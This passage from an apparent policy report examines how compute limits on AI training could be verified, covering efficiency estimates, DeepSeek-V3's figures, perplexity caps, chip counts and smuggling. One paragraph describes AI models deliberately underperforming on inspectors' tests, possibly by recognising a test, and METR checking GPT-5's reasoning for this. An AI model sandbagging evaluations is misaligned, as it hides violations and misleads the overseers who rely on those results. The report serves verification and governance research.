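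Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, instead trained small models with every combination of publicly known methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, at no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, and left out everything developers do after a model's initial training.

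*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares newer results with an older estimate of a 2.83-fold gain per year. The table includes this estimate with the others. The yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues and for Patel and Han are calculated from their totals for longer periods.

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | about 1.9× |
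| Older estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Published language models | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Exam scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.4× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the most efficient methods | 9× (3–40×) |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

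Part of the disagreement is that an algorithm's efficiency may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations that help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example, with invented numbers, of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the older one at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector therefore couldn't reliably measure a developer's efficiency by asking for a small-scale demonstration.

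There is also little reason to expect efficiency to improve at a steady rate. Scher and Thiergart warn that it could improve faster once AI systems automate more of the research, and most of the estimates above are based on models from 2025 or earlier.

The price of running a finished model is a poor guide to its training compute. Prices fall when chips get cheaper, when companies compete and when developers make models smaller. A small model can reach a high standard if its developer trains it on far more text, which takes more training compute but makes the model cheaper to run than a larger one of the same standard. Patel and Han write that frontier models are "up to 100x overtrained" relative to the cheapest way of training them, partly for this reason.

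### How large an understatement could stay hidden

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors trust that figure. Some time later, another developer releases a model that does equally well on every test. This is how much compute the second developer would need, depending on how fast methods had improved:

| Yearly efficiency gain | One year later (FLOP) | Two years later (FLOP) |
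| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

After one year, a developer that had used 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare 1.7 × 10²⁴, and the inspectors could not rule it out. This 20-fold understatement would put the declared compute below a fifth of the European threshold, when the true figure was more than three times the threshold. With the 3 to 40 range from Ho and colleagues, the possible understatement would be 13-fold. With Barnett's range, it would reach 400-fold after two years, so the comparison is of little use without a recent reference model.

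Better research could narrow these ranges, which partly reflect disagreement about the average rate, but the variation between individual models is harder to remove. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the developer of a typical model could declare about a sixth of its true compute, and the model would look about as efficient as one at the 90th percentile. Inspectors who investigated every model that looked at least that efficient would mostly be investigating honest developers.

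The 41-fold spread covers models of all sizes from ten main developers, and the largest models may vary less. Comparisons within one model family should work better because the methods are the same. On the scale from Ho and colleagues, 0.3 units is about half the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If one member of a family scored that far above the line through the others, its true compute would be roughly 4 to 12 times the declared figure, depending on *k*. The test works only if the declarations for the other members are honest. If a developer understated the whole family's compute by the same factor, the entire line would shift and no model would stand out.

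### The DeepSeek-V3 check

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to its technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours of time on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to satisfy US export rules. That is enough information to compare the two standard ways of calculating compute. The model's size and data give:

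6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chip time is 2.788 million hours × 3,600, or about 10¹⁰ seconds, so each chip must have averaged:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

An H800 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. DeepSeek used 8-bit for much of the work. Utilisation was therefore about 33 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Both are plausible for a large run on chips with slower connections than the standard H100. Utilisation of 90 per cent would have suggested that the declared hours were too low for the declared model.

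The doubts were mostly about money. DeepSeek priced the chip time at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million, and in January 2025 many people thought this was the whole cost of a model that rivalled expensive American ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost well over a billion dollars. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

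Much of this was compatible with the report, which stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The low cost of the declared run is therefore no evidence that the research behind it cost little. The run would have occupied DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips for 57 days, and a company with 50,000 chips could easily have spared them.

The calculation shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true, because DeepSeek supplied all of them. Outsiders can confirm the model's size, since the company published the model, but they can't count the tokens or the chip hours. If DeepSeek had used three times as many of both as it declared, the calculated utilisation would have been the same, and the true total would have been about 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold.

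V3's performance doesn't settle the question either. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's models use compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, which is modest next to Microsoft's factor of 60.5, so hidden compute isn't needed to explain the company's results. But Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's compute from its parameters and training tokens, so a developer that undercounted its tokens would appear more efficient. A factor of three is also small compared with the ordinary variation between models.

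### Other reasons for a misleading result

Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a process called *distillation*. The student model gains some of the benefit of the compute used to train its teacher, but that compute isn't counted in the student's total. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimates for this reason. DeepSeek reports distilling reasoning skills into V3 from its own R1 series of models. A distilled model can look suspicious even when its developer has declared every operation, and a developer that hid compute can claim that it used distillation.

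Developers also add a lot of capability after *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. *Reasoning models* are trained this way and use extra compute at run time to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

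Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how far capability can drift from pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The table follows the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and uses Anthropic's own capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
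| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but the second-lowest capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

An inspector who ignored this stage could greatly overestimate a model's training compute. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28 on the scale from Ho and colleagues. With their central value of *k*, that difference corresponds to 21 times as much training compute, although the two models' pretraining was about equally good. Some of the difference may be real training compute, since California's law counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total, but the compute o1 uses to answer each question is not training compute.

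Test questions sometimes leak into training data, which inflates a model's score. Developers can also train for a particular kind of test without seeing the questions. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread in efficiency between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They think this may be because some developers had targeted mathematics. Inspectors can limit both problems by writing new questions and covering many subjects.

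Deliberate underperformance is more serious for verification because it hides a violation. A developer could train a model to do badly on the skills that inspectors test, or give inspectors a weakened version. Some models might also underperform without the developer intending it, if they recognise a test. METR, an independent evaluator, looked for deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that it was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to get both kinds of evidence.

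### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these tests require someone outside the company to have access to the model. In "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", Axios reported in November 2026 that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company can profit from such a model without selling access to it, for example by using it for research.

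This is a large gap, because the unreleased models are probably the ones that took the most compute. A developer can train a model and use it for months without giving outsiders a chance to test it, whereas a foam factory that uses CFC-11 always loses some of it to the air. Outsiders might still learn of the model if the developer's other products improve unexpectedly or its staff talk. A government that trained a model in breach of a treaty would have even less reason to let anyone try it.

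### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss limiting capability directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that they track *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss:

Loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

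According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

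On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that it had drawbacks as a limit. He said that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and that capping it could push developers to rely more on that stage, which may be more dangerous. He also argued that loss is easy to game because, in oaoage's summary, developers can shift the number by changing how they set up the training or format the test.

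In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme way to get around such a limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, and Larsen et al. think auditors would have to read the training code and data to find them. They still support the proposal as a first standard, if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

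Comparing companies is also difficult because each one measures loss on its own private code and splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, they will report losses per token of 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set.

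Models could still improve under a cap on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the capabilities of reasoning models that anyone can download rose 52 per cent as fast at a given perplexity as those of the best such models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent).

Perplexity has an advantage over compute for a regulator that wants to limit capability, because it already includes the effect of better pretraining methods and nobody has to estimate algorithmic efficiency. For the same reason, it can't verify a compute declaration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggested the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had solved its problems with larger training runs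 and was applying two years of accumulated research at the same time. If so, physical compute and efficiency jumped together, and the published curve doesn't show how much each contributed.

Perplexity is also self-reported. Outsiders can't normally measure it for a closed model, because companies release the finished product and not the pretrained version. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators who would work inside the companies.

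### How capabilities do on the six tests

| Test | Observed capabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Hard to avoid producing | Fairly well for a model on public sale; poorly if the developer keeps it in-house or weakens it |
| Measurable from outside | Well after release, not at all before |
| Convertible into the counted quantity | Poorly: plausible answers can differ by a factor of 20 after one year |
| Free of large confounders | Poorly: better methods, distillation and reinforcement learning all look like extra compute |
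| Attributable to a party | Well for the company that releases the model, less well for the source of a distilled model's abilities |
| Timely | Poorly: testing starts after training has ended, often months later |

Capability tests can still draw attention to an unexpected model, much as the global CFC-11 figures drew attention to the readings from Gosan. But South Korea controlled those readings, whereas the developer whose model is being checked holds the equivalent records of the tokens and chip hours used in training.

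## Counting chips, and combining the count with inspections and insiders

A few companies make nearly all the chips that train large AI models, so analysts can estimate how many exist without asking AI developers. If the total is well above the number that owners declare, some chips are in places that inspectors don't know about. But a chip count gives only an upper limit on how much undeclared training could have taken place. To find out whether any did, inspectors need access to sites, monitoring devices or people who know about the training.

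### The chip balance

If every owner had to declare its AI chips, the numbers should balance:

Chips made − failed and retired chips = chips declared across all owners

If the right-hand side is smaller, the difference is the number of missing chips. Like the Montreal Protocol's formula for consumption, the balance measures supply, so nobody has to monitor how the chips are used. It must cover every owner, including cloud providers and dealers with chips in a warehouse, because a chip that changes owners should move from one declaration to another.

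The missing chips set a ceiling on undeclared compute:

Maximum undeclared compute in a year = missing chips × peak speed × seconds in a year

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and a year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. A million missing H100s could perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for about 126 training runs at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

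The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips. Its shares are fractions of the world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's data.

| Missing H100s | Share of all chips | Ceiling (FLOP a year) | At 40% utilisation (FLOP a year) | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
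| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 126 |

The figures would double in 8-bit arithmetic. The count has to record each chip's type because a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

A world total would have to be extremely accurate to rule out a single run. Suppose analysts assume that 5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips have failed or been retired, when the true figure is 4 per cent. About 200,000 more chips would then be working than the analysts think, enough for 25 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Inspectors could avoid much of this error by tracking individual chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that follows every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would then know which chips were missing without relying on an average failure rate.

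### Why the count is feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten list several stages of production that one to three companies dominate. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

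The memory makers' sales could provide a second count. As a hypothetical example, if they sold 80 million stacks of memory for AI chips and each chip used eight, factories could have made up to 10 million chips. If a chip maker recorded only 8 million, the other 2 million would need explaining. Faulty parts and unsold stock might account for some of them.

These records belong to chip makers and their suppliers, so an AI developer can't lower the count by understating its own compute. The count is less independent if one government controls both the factories and the training projects. Under the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not track. They don't analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is probably the harder problem. They think secret factories are unlikely to be able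 to make frontier chips in the next few years, because plants that make such chips are so large and complex.

The same chip can train a model, answer users' questions or sit idle, and even an accurate count of chips doesn't show which. An owner can therefore declare all its chips but understate what it did with them.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

No treaty yet obliges owners to declare their chips, so the nearest thing to a balance is a comparison of total production with the chips that analysts can trace:

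| Frontier AI chips | Millions |
| --- | --- |
| Total | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China but not to a particular company | 1.1 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace much of the last two groups, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. This is their judgement rather than a measurement. The remaining gap would not be evidence of wrongdoing, since many of the chips may belong to small companies that nobody has looked into.

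Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. The same comparison found that the data centres Epoch AI had located held only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI's later estimate of 46 per cent is a share of computing capacity, not of chips.

Some of the untraced chips have probably gone to China illegally. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as large-scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), Huang blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to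 computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. Nvidia's sales records therefore don't show where every chip ends up.

Several recent cases involve Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found later imports of Nvidia chips worth $787 million. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be nearly 16,000 chips. If they were as fast as B200s, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. The imports don't show that the chips reached China, and Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

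Investigators have had some success tracing individual machines. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the manufacturer, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Sales records helped explain the route only after somebody had found the rack.

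Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country. Singapore has charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips, almost enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. These cases confirm that chips go missing in large enough quantities to matter, but they are too few and too uncertain to show how many chips are smuggled in total.

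### Rules on chip location in late 2026

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips are. Under the Chip Security Act, every advanced AI chip sent abroad would need some means of checking that nobody has diverted it, and the Commerce Department would set the requirement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

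The department could choose among facility inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves. To use signals, a trusted server would send a message to a chip and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. A slow reply is harder to interpret because the network may be busy.

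The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays both statements from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment, but Foster's account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying a chip's identity and location. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the US government will be able to use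 the results in audits.

The bill may not produce results quickly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed "periodic" on-site audits to satisfy it. Rehman argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification.

Even a strict version would leave most of the chip balance unfinished. It covers chips exported from the United States, not those in American data centres, and a chip's location doesn't identify its user. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on 16 November because customers can use restricted chips remotely through data centres in third countries. China is also unlikely to join a register that grew out of export controls against it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow,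 2026) reports the Chinese government's objections to the three bills.

### Three verification proposals

A treaty on AI would need more than export rules. Scher and Thiergart begin with ways to verify where chips are. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. Checking locations remotely would spare owners the visits, but chips would need better protection for the secret keys that prove their identity.

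Once inspectors know where the chips are, Scher and Thiergart would have each data centre keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would verify as many of the entries as they could, then work out how much chip time remained:

Unverified chip-hours = total chip-hours − verified chip-hours

Inspectors can clear a site if its unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to verify 92 per cent of them. For a million H100s spread over several sites, they would have to verify 99.2 per cent, because the unverified hours at different sites add up.

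Baker and colleagues focus on verifying such entries. They divide the task into four questions: whether declared models and outputs came from the declared work, whether those models have the required properties, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether anyone is hiding chips. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure power and similar quantities. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed.

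*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, sorts the measures in eight proposals, including these two, into three tasks: preventing violations involving monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding chips already hidden. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations and six would track production, but only three would inspect chip factories. The other proposals that track production would therefore need someone else to confirm the first number in the balance.

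The mechanisms differ most in whose cooperation they need:

| Mechanism | What it can reveal | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip makers' production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Access to records, but not the AI developer's |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Access to the site |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Secure hardware in or beside the chip |
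| Security features in chips | What the chip ran, in detail | Secure chips, and perhaps replacement of old ones |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | New devices at the site |
| Power sensors, with some work run again | Whether declared work is accurate and accounts for the chip time | Sensors and a computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Staff willing to report, and protection for them |
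| Interviews | Any kind of violation | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Possibly no cooperation |

Satellite imaging also requires no permission, but it is mainly useful for finding large sites. Almost every method of determining what a chip ran requires access to the site or information from a person.

Much of the technology also isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they describe need years of development. One of the quicker options is a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip and checks its work. They think engineers could design and test one version of it in under two years. In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart would rely on access instead of technology, for example by sending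 inspectors to count chips that can't yet report their own location.

### Inspections and insiders

An owner's refusal of an inspection can also be informative. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia first became suspicious of Megaspeed when it would not let Nvidia's staff look at servers still in their boxes. Nvidia then put Megaspeed on a list of customers it would not supply. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could count a refusal as a breach of procedure, and that nuclear inspectors can presume it indicates a real violation. Refusal is still indirect evidence, since a company may be protecting commercial secrets.

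Staff can provide direct evidence of how chips were used. A large training run involves engineers, data-centre technicians and managers, some of whom will know which model the chips trained and for how long. The closest precedent in the ozone cases is the Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11.

The three papers differ somewhat on how far to rely on insiders. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues agree that these methods are simple and could start with little preparation, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about any hidden activity and how loyal they are. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces.

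The number of people makes a large difference. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent for 20 people and 87 per cent for 200. In reality the chances are not independent, because fear of a government or belief in its project can keep everyone quiet at once. The calculation therefore probably overstates how much a large workforce raises the chance of a report in a repressive state. Baker and colleagues devote part of their analysis to protecting whistleblowers from state suppression.

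Intelligence agencies may be able to work without the cooperation of the state they are checking, which makes them valuable when that state admits no inspectors. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal its sources, so other countries have to decide whether to trust its conclusion. South Korea's air measurements did not have this problem, because other scientists could examine the data.

On the six tests for an independent signal, a chip count and insiders have largely different weaknesses:

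| Test | Chip count | Insiders and intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to avoid producing | Well: large runs need chips that few companies can make | Fairly well for a run that many people know about |
| Measurable from outside | Fairly well, with suppliers' records | Mixed: intelligence may need no permission, but interviews do |
| Convertible into the counted quantity | Well as a ceiling, poorly as an estimate | Well only if a witness has detailed records |
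| Free of large confounders | Poorly: failed, unsold and untraced chips all look alike | Mixed: witnesses can be mistaken or have a grudge |
| Attributable to a party | Poorly for a missing chip | Well if the account is specific |
| Timely | Well: the chips exist before training begins | Unpredictable |

### Cost, secrecy and chips that already exist

Inspectors, sensors and trusted computers all cost money, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the cost to rise if the compute needed for a violation falls, because more companies and states would need monitoring. They argue in response that automatic checks would let permitted work continue and reduce the need for permanent inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest concentrating AI chips in fewer places, which would also reduce the number of governments that have to take part.

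Secrecy is a more serious objection. A company's models and code are valuable, and a government may fear that inspectors will steal them or learn about military work. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, have both sides vet the devices, and analyse the data without revealing the models. Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that needs no access to code. It limits the flow of data into and out of each group of chips, so that a group can still answer users but cannot join others in large-scale training. These replies are only partly convincing, because rerunning declared work requires a cluster that rival states both trust, which Scher and Thiergart themselves call "a tall order".

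Verification can also concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. Some verification devices could also switch chips off, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Chips that already exist, like the bank in the CFC-11 calculation, are a stock from earlier years that complicates every later estimate. Most older chips were not built for secure remote checks. Baker and colleagues say some network taps and sensors could be added to existing hardware, which would avoid replacing all of it. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that owners declare their existing chips when an agreement begins, followed by a search for any left out. If inspectors track all new chips from then on, the search has to succeed only once.

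A hidden stock would not lose its importance quickly, though. Old chips fail, but as training methods improve, fewer chips are needed to produce the same model. If efficiency triples in a year, which is near the low end of the published estimates, a model that would take 8,000 H100s a year to train now could be trained in the same time with about 2,700 a year later.
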